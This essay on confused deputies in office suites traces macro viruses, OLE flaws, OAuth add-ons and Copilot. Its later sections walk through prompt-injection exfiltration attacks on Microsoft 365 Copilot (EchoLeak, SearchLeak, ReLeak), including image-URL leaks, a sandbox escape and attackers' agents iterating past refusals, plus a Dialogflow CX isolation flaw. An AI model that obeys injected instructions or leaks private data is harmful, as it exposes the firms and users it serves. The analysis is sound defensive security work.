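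Ruth's ordinary request fails Rajani and colleagues' test because the supplier can't write to the budget workbook, but his price list determines some of the numbers in it. Ruth wants this to happen, and for such cases they let a programmer explicitly approve the parts of a program where outside influence is intended. For an agent, someone would have to approve the supplier's influence over the prices without also approving his influence over who receives an email.

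### Deception, mistakes and excessive authority

An agent can misuse Ruth's authority because someone deceives it, because it makes a mistake, or because she gave it more authority than the task required. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Office suites had confused deputies long before agents existed. The Melissa virus of 1999 used a macro to make people's mail programs send infected documents to their contacts. One defence is to check each action against rules that the attacker's text can't change. A payment tool, for example, might accept only accounts that the firm has already verified. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can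 use. By default, none checked before running a tool whether the specific values in the call, such as the account that would receive money, were authorized. Developers can add this check, but the Android study gives some reason to doubt that most will.

An agent can also make a mistake without any attacker. Shane Mac's personal agent posted his bank balance in his company's Slack after confusing two similar names. It wasn't a confused deputy by Karp's definition, because nobody else had designated the channel. Giving the agent a capability for only the private chat group would have prevented the leak, because Mac had already specified where the report should go. But it wouldn't have prevented the agent from putting the wrong figures in the report.

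An agent can exceed its authority and still complete the task, which makes the mistake harder to notice. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) consider an assistant preparing a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Both methods produce the report, but the user may have authorized only one.

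Excessive authority increases the damage from both deception and mistakes. Tymshare's compiler needed to write one statistics file but could write anywhere in its directory. Permission to write only that file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics by naming the file as the place for debugging output. Karp therefore argues that the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions it needs, solves other problems but not the confused deputy problem.

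Least privilege would help Ruth considerably if her spreadsheet program let her share one sheet of a workbook. The agent could then update the prices without reading the salaries. But if she asked it to check whether the budget covered the salaries and post the answer to the team's channel, it would need access to both the salary sheet and the channel, and that access would also let it post the salaries. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a monitor cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders if it checks only capabilities and ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends.

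## How office suites failed at their interfaces and were repaired

On Friday 26 March 1999, organizations began to report a Word document that emailed itself to the contacts of people who opened it. Antivirus companies called the macro inside it Melissa. CERT (1999), a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in an advisory the next day that it knew of no new vulnerability that Melissa exploited. By Monday the macro had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to an FAQ that CERT published later. Some organizations had to take their mail systems offline, and one received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes.

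### Melissa's route from Word to Outlook

The Melissa virus usually arrived in an email from the account of someone the recipient knew. If the recipient opened the attached document and Word's settings allowed macros, Word ran the macro it contained. The macro lowered Word's security setting so that Word would run macros without asking in future. It then used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send the document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read. A mailing list counted as one entry, so 50 entries could include far more than 50 people.

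Melissa also copied itself into the template that Word uses for new documents, so it could send out the victim's own work. Suppose Ruth, whose template was infected, wrote a confidential forecast and gave it to a colleague whose computer was still clean. When he opened the forecast, the macro would mail it to the first 50 entries in each of his address books, without either of them choosing to send it.

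Each application worked as designed. Word ran the macro in a document, and Outlook looked up addresses and sent mail when another program called its automation interface. Windows let the macro read the address book because the user was allowed to read it. But nothing checked the requests that passed from Word to Outlook. The request to send mail came from a stranger's document, and Outlook treated it like a request from the user, which made Outlook a confused deputy.

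Some comparisons suggest that this transfer mattered more than the macro itself. Word macro viruses had existed since 1995, and by 1998 there were over 1,000 variants for Word and other products. CERT said that Melissa differed from them in its speed. On Macs, Melissa could infect Word documents but couldn't send mail, so it spread more slowly. On a Windows computer without Outlook, it spread only when people shared infected files. A victim who read mail in another program was still exposed if Outlook was installed, so an application she never used could make opening a Word document more dangerous.

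Mail administrators could block messages with Melissa's usual subject line, but CERT warned that such filters would fail as soon as someone changed the pattern. By 24 May, Melissa was also spreading in files whose names ended in .rtf. Antivirus programs skipped these files by default because genuine Rich Text Format files can't contain macros. But these were Word documents with a new ending, and Word still recognized them. Melissa got past the antivirus programs because they and Word used different rules to decide a file's type.

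### Embedded objects

Like a macro, an object embedded in a document through Object Linking and Embedding (OLE) can cause another program's code to run. Microsoft developed OLE in the early 1990s.

When a document contains an embedded chart, Word reads the identity of the component that handles the chart from the file and requests that component from Windows. Windows looks it up in a central registry and loads its code, often into Word's own memory. Word then passes the stored data to the component, because only the component can read the format. Whoever made the document therefore chose both the code that Word loads and the data that code receives.

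In *Attacking Interoperability*, a 2015 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Li and Sun argued that this loading process was badly designed. Windows had several hundred components made for embedding, but its registry listed several thousand components of all kinds, and a document could name nearly any of them. Windows couldn't tell whether a component was suitable for embedding until it had loaded the code, and an unsuitable one stayed loaded. Every application a user installed could add more components to the registry.

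Li and Sun, who worked for Intel Security, said that OLE had played a part in almost all earlier critical zero-day attacks on Office and WordPad. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before the software's maker has a fix for it. In some of these attacks the flaw was elsewhere, and OLE only helped the attacker exploit it. Li and Sun said that Internet Explorer, unlike Office, checked a list of approved components before loading one. Office did respect Microsoft's list of banned components, but a ban helps only after someone has found the problem. They urged Microsoft to reconsider the loading process and perhaps redesign it.

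Ten years later, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful of What You Embed* that many flaws remained. They sorted 21 publicly known OLE vulnerabilities into three classes by cause, then built a tool to look for more of each kind. On Windows 10, the tool examined 7,361 registered components and identified 257 made for embedding. It loaded components through test documents, fed altered data to those made for embedding, and watched for crashes and for libraries loaded from unsafe places. The researchers confirmed 26 vulnerabilities across several versions of Windows and related products.

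| Cause | Known cases surveyed | New cases confirmed | New cases that could let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office loads a component that was never meant for embedding | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Windows loads a component's code library from the wrong place | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| A component mishandles the data stored in the document | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 26 flaws received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security vulnerabilities. Those 17 and one flaw without a CVE number could potentially allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program of his choice on the victim's computer. The other eight could at least crash the application.

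The cases of mishandled data are flaws inside one component, but the 13 cases of unsuitable components are harder to classify. Many involved an ordinary programming mistake, such as using memory before putting anything in it. But a mistake in a component's start-up code may be harmless if only the component's own application can start it, and become a vulnerability once any document can. Microsoft had added checks on which components Office would load, but Tian and colleagues found them inadequate.

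Microsoft fixed the reported vulnerabilities in batches between early 2022 and March 2024. A separate OLE flaw that allowed remote code execution needed a fix in January 2025 (Rapid7, *Windows OLE Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2025). Tian and colleagues recommended a list of approved components, like Internet Explorer's, and isolation for unvetted ones. They also found that attackers exploited fewer Office vulnerabilities in recent years than around 2017, and they attribute the decline partly to Microsoft's patches and partly to the retirement of old features.

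Old features are hard to retire because people want to open old documents. Office included another company's equation editor, dating from 2000. Microsoft replaced it in 2007 but kept the old program so that existing equations would still work. The program had a serious flaw that went undetected for 17 years, and several espionage groups exploited the flaw after it was discovered. A document could start the program even on the computer of someone who had never written an equation, until Microsoft removed it in January 2018.

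### Macro warnings

Word already had a defence against macro viruses when Melissa appeared. Microsoft (1999) pointed out that its applications, by default, warned users when they opened a document with macros and asked whether to enable them. Word 2000 also had a stricter setting that ignored macros without asking unless they came from a source the user had chosen to trust.

Word showed the same warning for any document that contained macros, whether they added up a column or mailed the document to 50 people. Answering it took little effort, but users in an office that relied on macros saw it constantly, and the right answer was nearly always yes.

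Melissa ran when users responded to the warning by enabling macros, and it then turned the warning off. Unpatched copies of Word 97 could also run macros in templates without asking. A variant called Papa, which used Excel and mailed itself to 60 contacts, arrived in an email that told readers to ignore the warning, so the attacker could advise users on the decision that was supposed to stop the attack.

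Criminals still relied on this weakness twenty years later. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) examined malicious files sent to businesses and found 1,370 malicious documents, but only 158 samples associated with a publicly known vulnerability. When run in isolation, the documents commonly asked the reader to enable their active content, which then downloaded and installed the real malware. About 23% of the malicious documents had names that resembled those of ordinary business files. These figures don't show how often the warning worked, because they don't include how many readers refused. They do suggest that persuading people was easier, or at least more popular, than finding a flaw in the software.

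### Outlook's limits on other programs

In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU virus also spread around the world by reading Outlook's address book and sending mail. On 15 May, Microsoft (2000) announced an update that would restrict other programs' use of Outlook. Microsoft released it on 7 June, according to its support article *OL98*.

The update restricted the transfer that Melissa had used. When another program tried to read addresses or send a message, Outlook asked the user for permission. Microsoft's *OL2000*, an article for developers, explains that the user could click No at once but had to wait five seconds to click Yes. She could also allow a program to read addresses for up to ten minutes. The update also blocked several types of attachment that can contain programs and disabled most automatic scripts in email.

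This prompt gave users better information than a macro warning did. Users can't easily predict what a document's macros will do, but they have good reason to be suspicious if they have only opened a document and then see a prompt to let Outlook send mail. The guard also worked for requests from any kind of document or program.

The update disrupted legitimate uses of Outlook, though. Steven Sinofsky, who ran Microsoft's Office business, called it an "unprecedented step" to limit popular functions in this way. Businesses had built thousands of their own tools on top of Outlook. Those tools could send mail just as viruses did, so Outlook couldn't use that behavior to tell them apart. Outlook now asked for permission even during routine tasks in Microsoft's own Team Folders, a feature for sharing information in a group, and Microsoft warned that a user who refused might see a script error. The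 update also stopped other programs from pressing the Send button. Microsoft acknowledged that this could break aids for disabled users, since some aids operate Outlook that way.

Programs could still send mail through Collaborative Data Objects, a separate programming interface. The update removed this interface from Outlook 98, but Microsoft said it could not do the same for Outlook 2000. A further update, described in Microsoft's *Outlook 2000 developer information about the CDO E-mail Security Update*, added prompts to this interface too. Later email worms, such as Mydoom in 2004, avoided these restrictions by carrying their own code for sending mail. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* also notes that the guard didn't prevent users from sending viruses themselves.

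Microsoft, which sold Outlook, predicted in 2000 that the update could "greatly help eradicate" viruses like Melissa and ILOVEYOU. The evidence that it did is weaker than the evidence that Microsoft's later block on macros worked. Users of Outlook 98 and Outlook 2000 had to download the guard themselves, so many probably never had it. Microsoft turned it on by default starting with Outlook 2002.

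### Marks on files from the internet

Neither macro warnings nor the Outlook guard took account of where a document had come from. Since Windows XP Service Pack 2 in 2004, Windows has been able to record this by attaching a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. The label is a simple form of provenance, the record of where data came from.

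A mark does nothing until an application checks it, so by itself it barely inconveniences users. It is also crude. A price list from Ruth's real supplier gets the same mark as a forged one, because both came from the internet.

Files can lose the mark or never receive it, and Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists several ordinary ways this happens. Windows can store the mark only on disks that use its NTFS file system, which excludes many USB sticks. Files that OneDrive copies to a computer don't have the mark, and neither do files opened from a SharePoint site directly in a desktop application. A user can also remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties. Attackers used container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, because Windows marked the container but could leave the document inside unmarked.

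A more basic limit is that the mark applies to the file and doesn't follow information copied out of it. When Ruth copies prices from a marked price list into the budget workbook, the workbook isn't marked, although some of its numbers now come from outside the firm. That is reasonable if the danger lies in the file's code, since she copied only numbers, but it wouldn't be if the numbers or words themselves could do harm.

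### Protected View

Office 2010 used the mark in a feature called Protected View. When Word, Excel or PowerPoint opens a marked file, it shows the contents but disables macros, embedded objects and the loading of material from other computers. A yellow bar has a button to enable editing.

Protected View doesn't inconvenience someone who only wants to read a document, and it removes most of the danger. Someone who wants to change the document has to click the button to leave Protected View, for a reason unconnected with safety. Ruth can copy prices from a supplier's file while it stays protected, but she has to leave Protected View to fill in a form the supplier sends her.

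Any process that strips the mark from a file also removes Protected View. Once a file is out of Protected View, the warnings a user sees may depend on its format. Tian and colleagues report that Office 2016 warned users before activating an embedded object in an ordinary Word document, but gave no warning when the same document was in Rich Text Format. Someone had reported this behaviour to Microsoft in 2016, and Microsoft didn't consider it a vulnerability.

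Tian and colleagues also found a way around Protected View by combining a flaw in an embedded object with a separate bug that, on its own, only crashed Office. Microsoft's policy was not to issue security updates for bugs that only cause crashes. The policy is sensible for such a bug in isolation, since the user can restart the program, but in combination with the other flaw, the crash helped an attacker run code. The researchers told Microsoft about the method before they published it.

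They needed such a method, which is some evidence that Protected View works. Nearly all of the flaws they found depended on Office loading an embedded object, which it wouldn't do in Protected View. This doesn't show how often real users get past Protected View the easier way, by clicking the button.

### Blocking macros by default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would stop offering users a simple way to run macros in files from the internet. Office had shown a warning bar, but users could still enable macros by clicking a button. Microsoft made the change because attackers were persuading users to click it, according to a statement by the company's Kellie Eickmeyer quoted by the technology news site Thurrott.

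The new rule applies to marked files with macros. Office runs the macros if the file is in a folder that the user or employer has designated as trusted, or if a trusted publisher has digitally signed them. Otherwise it follows the employer's policy. If there is no policy, Office runs macros in files that the user had approved before the change and blocks all others, showing a red bar without a button to enable them. The user can still remove the mark in the file's properties.

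Microsoft began previewing its default block on macros from the web on 12 April 2022 but soon withdrew it from the main version of Office. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported that user feedback was the reason. Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July. Many firms on slower update schedules received the block in October 2022 or January 2023, and Microsoft Project got it only in August 2024. The block doesn't apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

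Much of the burden falls on administrators. Microsoft advises them to find out which departments use macros, where the files are, and whether their suppliers can sign the macros. Every exception they create also changes whose macros Office will run. If a firm trusts a shared folder, Office will run macros from anyone who can save a file there. If it trusts a publisher, Office will run every macro validly signed with that publisher's certificate, and the decision also affects other Windows programs.

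The evidence that this repair had an effect is much better than for the earlier repairs. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counted attacks in the email that the security company monitors. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of attachments with macros fell by about 66%, while the number of campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%.

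Those figures end a month before the main roll-out began, so attackers must have been responding largely to Microsoft's announcements and the preview. Microsoft had also announced a block on an older type of Excel macro in October 2021. And a single criminal group could shift Proofpoint's numbers considerably, as one did in March 2022.

Later data make the decline more convincing. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reported that macros barely appeared in the campaigns Proofpoint saw in nearly six months of 2023. IBM independently found that spam with malicious documents that used Office's main macro language fell 93% in one year. For two decades, macro warnings had let users enable macros with one click, and requiring a few more steps seems to have made the attack unprofitable.

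Attackers turned to other methods. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reported a 173% increase in cases involving container files from 2021 to 2022. A Microsoft update in November 2022 then sharply reduced the use of disk images, according to SC Media's *Default macro blocking prompts new malware distribution modes* (2023), and attackers moved on to web-page attachments and PDF files containing links. Proofpoint's researchers said that none of these methods had become a reliable replacement for macros, and that attackers now changed methods much more often. These figures count attacks by method, so they don't show whether fewer people became victims, although attackers are presumably worse off if they have to keep inventing new methods.

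### Permissions for add-ons in cloud suites

When suites moved to the web, outside companies could offer add-ons that reached a user's mail without running a macro on her computer. The user gave the add-on permission to use her account, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without learning the password. The suite lists the permissions the application requests, and the user accepts or refuses.

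In May 2017 an attack on Google's users did much of what Melissa had done, without a macro. According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017), victims received what looked like an invitation from a contact to open a Google Doc. The link led to the attacker's application, which asked for access to the victim's account on the pretext of opening the document. If the victim agreed, it sent the same invitation to people in her contact list.

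Google's permission system worked as designed. The application asked for access, the user granted it, and Google's servers then accepted the application's requests because it had valid permission. But the user had been deceived about who was asking and why, and the system had no dependable way to check either.

Google could repair the damage much faster than anyone could in 1999. Someone had to clean Melissa off each of 100,000 computers, but the Google attack depended on permissions that Google controlled, and the company ended it within an hour by revoking them. Google said that fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected, though with more than a billion people using Gmail, that could still mean hundreds of thousands. BBC News' *Google Docs users hit by phishing scam* (2017) quoted Google as saying that the attacker had obtained contact information but no other data. Within days Google had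 also tightened its rules for applications that use OAuth, according to Dark Reading's *Google Ratchets Up OAuth Policies in Wake of Phishing Attacks* (2017).

Legitimate add-ons can also be a danger, because they can affect each other. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied add-ons for the chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees use these add-ons to send email, start video calls or approve changes to software without leaving the chat.

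Both services check permissions at two levels. An add-on first needs an OAuth permission for a whole category of data, such as messages in private channels. The service then checks whether the add-on may use a particular item. In Slack, an add-on can read a private channel only if someone has invited it. Chen and colleagues found gaps in the second level. Slack limited which public channels an add-on could post in, for instance, but not which users it could message directly. The researchers concluded that both services violated least privilege and complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access.

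Researchers demonstrated three kinds of attack in their own private workspaces. In one, a malicious add-on sent commands to another add-on in a user's name. Suppose Ruth has connected her email to the chat service so that she can send an email by typing a command. She has also allowed a second add-on to post on her behalf, perhaps to share files. The second add-on can post an email command, and the email add-on will carry it out because it appears to come from Ruth. The second add-on can therefore send email as Ruth, even though she never gave it access to her email.

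The researchers also showed that one add-on could take over a command meant for another, so that a user who tried to start a video call got a fake one. Finally, an add-on could obtain private messages it had no permission to read.

Chen and colleagues used the public descriptions of 2,460 Slack add-ons and 1,304 Teams add-ons to estimate how many were exposed. They judged 61% of the Slack add-ons and 33% of the Teams add-ons potentially vulnerable to commands given in a user's name. In Slack, 23% asked for the permissions that an attacker would need to give such commands. These figures are based on the add-ons' declared features. The researchers couldn't examine the code, which runs on the developers' own servers, and didn't test every add-on, so some may have protections that the descriptions don't mention.

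Hidden code is also a problem for Slack and Microsoft. When either reviews an add-on for its official directory, it can compare the requested permissions with the advertised features, but the developer can change the add-on's behaviour afterwards. By default, any user could install any add-on from any source without other users being notified, and had to accept all its permissions or none. Removing an add-on ended its access to the chat service, but not necessarily to the user's email or other outside accounts.

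Slack and Microsoft both confirmed that the attacks worked, but neither classified them as security vulnerabilities. They regarded a workspace as a trusted environment, assumed that an attacker would first have to deceive someone, and expected administrators to control which add-ons people installed. The last expectation fits badly with a default that lets everyone install them. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2022) formed a similar impression from their own discussions with vendors for *Hazard Integrated*, a separate study of team chat services. They found that the vendors hadn't thought through which attackers they were defending against, and that some of the vendors' assumptions contradicted each other.

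Chen and colleagues suggested that the services ask the user to confirm every interaction between add-ons, and that they prevent two add-ons from using the same command name. They thought this would fix most of the problems. But people install these add-ons to avoid extra steps, and the researchers called their proposal "user-hostile". Outlook's users might have said the same of its prompts in 2000. The researchers offered the proposal as a temporary measure until someone redesigns the permission system.

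## Published attacks on assistants built into office suites

An add-on from an outside company can reach a user's files only after someone grants it permission. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office suite, can read any email or file that its user can. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could use Copilot's access to steal a firm's internal data by emailing one of its employees. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

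### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot from public material, without reproducing it. The attacker has no account at the firm and can't give Copilot a request directly, but can email an employee, who doesn't have to open the message. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, its software searches her mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context with her question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the context contains the attacker's instructions alongside the firm's data.

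The model follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes some of that data. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything. The attacker could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee would see at most what looked like a broken image.

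Copilot couldn't send email on its own at the time, so an administrator who listed its tools might have concluded that it couldn't send data out of the firm. The data left because Copilot's answer appeared on a screen, and few people would think of displaying an answer as a permission.

The attack had to get past three defenses that Microsoft had built into Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume that Microsoft also had a fourth, an ordinary mail filter.

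| Guard | What it was built to check | Why EchoLeak passed | What it didn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Whether incoming mail is spam or carries malware | The email was plain text without a malicious attachment | What an assistant might later do with the text |
| Injection classifier | Whether text contains instructions aimed at Copilot | The email read like a message to its human recipient | Which internal data would join the text in the context |
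| Link removal | Whether Copilot's answer contains links or images from outside | The filter didn't recognize a less common way of writing them | Whether the address contained internal data, and who had asked for it |
| Browser content policy | Whether an image comes from an approved site | The request went to an approved Microsoft Teams service | Where that service would send the request next |

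Two facts together would have exposed the attack: the image's address contained internal data, and an outside sender had chosen where to send it. No guard had access to both. The mail filter and the classifier examined the email before Copilot combined it with anything else. The link filter and the browser policy examined the answer afterwards, when nothing in it showed which words came from whom. Ruth's rule about the salary sheet would also have failed here, because it applies to a whole path and each guard covered only one step.

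The attack also used two confused deputies, at least in the broader sense of the term. Copilot used the employee's permission to read internal data for someone who had no such permission. The Teams service was on the browser's approved list because Microsoft ran it, but it would fetch content from an address supplied by an outsider. This is much like Tyler Close's example of the dishonest storage service.

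EchoLeak relied partly on a programming error, unlike Melissa, in which every application worked as designed. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that Microsoft had forgotten to apply its link filter to the less common notation. If the filter had covered it, this version of the attack would have failed. But the mail search, the image display and the Teams service all worked as intended, and correcting the filter wouldn't change what happened when Copilot read a stranger's email.

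Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection took data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison writes that people had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products. EchoLeak was probably more distinctive because the victim didn't have to click anything.

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers didn't need to install anything. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. These options restore a trust boundary, but an assistant that ignored outside mail couldn't help Ruth with a supplier's price list.

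### SearchLeak

In June 2026 a second security company, Varonis, published another way to take data through Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a firm's mail, calendars and files. The attack needed one click from the victim, on a link to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that check for suspicious links were unlikely to block it. Text inside the link then reached Copilot as if the victim had typed it.

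As in EchoLeak, Copilot wrote an answer with an image whose address contained private data. Microsoft's guard turned such images into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the guard ran. The browser's content policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's address.

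Varonis points out that each weakness might have seemed manageable alone. Two of them were types of web flaw that engineers had known about for years, and an engineer who found only the Bing weakness might reasonably have given it a low priority. But the attack needed all three. The first let the attacker put an image into Copilot's answer, the second kept the guard from making the image harmless, and the third let the browser load it.

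The instructions in SearchLeak arrived through the channel for the user's own requests, so a system that labels text by channel would have marked them as trusted. In this respect the attack resembles cross-site request forgery. In EchoLeak, the instructions arrived in an outside email, which a system could in principle mark as untrusted before the model reads it.

Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Varonis published its report on 15 June. The report doesn't mention attackers using the flaw.

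### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak moved to Cato Networks when that company bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that the team had found. All three began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot read while answering an ordinary question, but they differed in how they sent the data out.

In one attack, an image request routed through Bing carried the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report, notes that the earlier SearchLeak attack used a similar channel but required a click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, and Cato reported the new flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft's fix therefore seems to have left at least one route through Bing open.

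Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in its address, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background then contacted that address, which sent the data out. In the researchers' tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

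The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. The researchers got past this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Lahav (2026) reported in August, in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, that the sandbox had also failed in an attack that began with a malicious document.

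The sandbox flaw lies mostly inside one component, since the sandbox didn't meet its own specification. The attack through generated files is much more like the feature interactions that cause problems in office suites. Copilot saved a file where the employee keeps her files, and the background service processed it like any other file. Closing the chat wouldn't have helped Ruth. If Copilot had asked her for permission to save a report, she would probably have agreed, not knowing that saving it could send data outside the firm.

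*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the route through Bing on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and has an interest in saying so, though Microsoft did have to make three separate repairs.

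Antipov reports that other AI agents, directed by the researchers, wrote tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers could presumably automate the same work. A classifier that blocks one phrasing of an attack gives weaker protection if a machine can keep trying others.

### Which boundaries failed more than once

The five attacks published as EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all targeted Microsoft's Copilot. In each, text from an outsider entered Copilot's context and the model treated it as instructions. Four began with an email and one with a link. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions did not stop EchoLeak or any of the ReLeak attacks.

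The browser's content policy failed three times, once through Teams and twice through Bing. The policy checked only the site that first received a request. An approved site can therefore pass data on to an unapproved one if it fetches content from an address chosen by someone else. Varonis advises firms to look for such services on their lists of approved sites, which is harder than checking whether each site belongs to a reputable company.

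The ability to write files and run programs made Copilot more useful, but it also gave data two new ways to leave, through background file processing and the code sandbox. Microsoft appears to have closed these routes one at a time while outside text could still influence the model. Li and Sun's objection to Office's list of banned components applies here too.

The absence of known attacks is some evidence that none occurred, especially because Microsoft runs the servers and can search its records. But victims of an attack would have had little chance of noticing it. An employee who saw a broken image would have had no reason to report it, and one whose data left through a background service might have seen nothing.

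### One edit permission in Google's agent platform

The attacks on Copilot used permissions that its user had. In July 2026 Varonis reported a different problem in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care. Permission to edit one AI agent also gave someone control over other agents. Dialogflow isn't part of an office suite, but its agents, like the applications in a suite, shared something that customers couldn't see.

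Developers can add short programs called Code Blocks to a Dialogflow agent, for example to check what a customer has typed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that the Code Blocks of all agents in the same Google Cloud project effectively ran in one shared environment. A Code Block added to one agent could alter software there that the other agents also used. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could then read the other agents' conversations and make those agents send messages, such as a request for a customer's password.

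Google let customers restrict the edit permission to one agent, but the underlying environment did not separate the agents in the same way. The restriction could therefore fail even when the permission check worked correctly. Shane Mac's bank balance reached his company's Slack partly because his personal agents shared connections in a similar way.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw could be exploited only by an insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account, and that it affected only agents that used Code Blocks. It also notes that a permission that appeared to allow editing content actually allowed running code.

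The programs could also connect freely to the internet. Google's VPC Service Controls let customers set up a perimeter meant to keep data from leaving protected services. But the shared environment sat outside that perimeter, so a customer could set up the perimeter correctly and still lose data through a Code Block.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first repair in April 2026 and a complete one in June, as SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations* confirms. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and reports that customers didn't need to do anything, according to the spokesperson. Varonis also knew of no attacks, but says that it and Google recommend checking for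 suspicious edits. The check seems worthwhile because Google's logs didn't record changes to the shared environment, but could record the edit to an agent that would have come first.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He argues that any system with all three will have the same security problem as EchoLeak, because a language model can't take account of where text came from once the software has joined it together in the context.

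The rule applies to the combination because each ability is ordinary by itself. Ruth's agent needs to read suppliers' mail, open the budget workbook and post to the team's channel. If it couldn't read outside text, a supplier couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't open anything private, it would have nothing worth stealing. If it couldn't send data out, a supplier could influence its answers but couldn't receive the salaries. Three administrators could each approve one of these abilities for good reasons, and the third approval would make the agent dangerous.

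A single application can supply all three parts. A mailbox holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail, so an agent connected only to a mailbox may already have them. An administrator who judges risk by counting connectors could miss this.

Part of the rule is true almost by definition. An attacker can use injected text to steal private data through an agent only if the agent can receive the text, reach the data and send it somewhere, so removing any one of these abilities is certain to stop the theft. The other part, that a system with all three will be vulnerable, is a prediction that could prove wrong, for example if models became reliable at ignoring instructions from outsiders.

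The prediction fits the attacks on Copilot well. All five had the three parts, and someone applying the rule in June 2025 would have expected more attacks after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. But the rule wouldn't have led them to examine background file processing. The hard part of applying it is recognizing how data could get out, since Copilot had a way to leak data even when it couldn't send email.

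These cases are also a one-sided test of the rule, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Nearly every useful office assistant reads outside text, handles private data and has some way to send data out. The rule therefore puts almost all of them in the same category, so a firm can't use it to judge which of two assistants is safer.

The Google case falls outside the rule, although it could also have ended in stolen data. The agents held private conversations and their environment had an open internet connection, but the attacker used an edit permission and a program. The model didn't have to read anything malicious, so keeping untrusted text away from it would have made no difference. Mac's leak also falls outside the rule, because it involved no attacker.

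Some harms don't require data to leave. Suppose Ruth's firm takes the rule as its whole policy and removes every way for her agent to send data out. The agent can still read suppliers' mail and edit the budget. Hidden text in a price list could lead it to delete a competitor's quote or enter the wrong price, and the supplier would benefit without seeing the workbook. An attacker needs only a way to influence an agent that has permission to change something that matters. Hardy's compiler destroyed billing records in much the same way, and the customer never read them.

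Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (who can learn something) from integrity (who can change it). Willison's rule is about confidentiality, so it shouldn't be expected to predict wrong changes. But confidentiality and integrity can be hard to separate in an office suite, because an agent that can change who has access to a shared file can use that permission to send data out.

The rule also doesn't cover attacks that deceive the reader. For example, the phishing emails that Barracuda studied contained a false request about a supplier's bank details. Such an attack wouldn't require the assistant to have private data or an outside connection, because the employee would make the payment herself.

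### EchoLeak and Melissa compared

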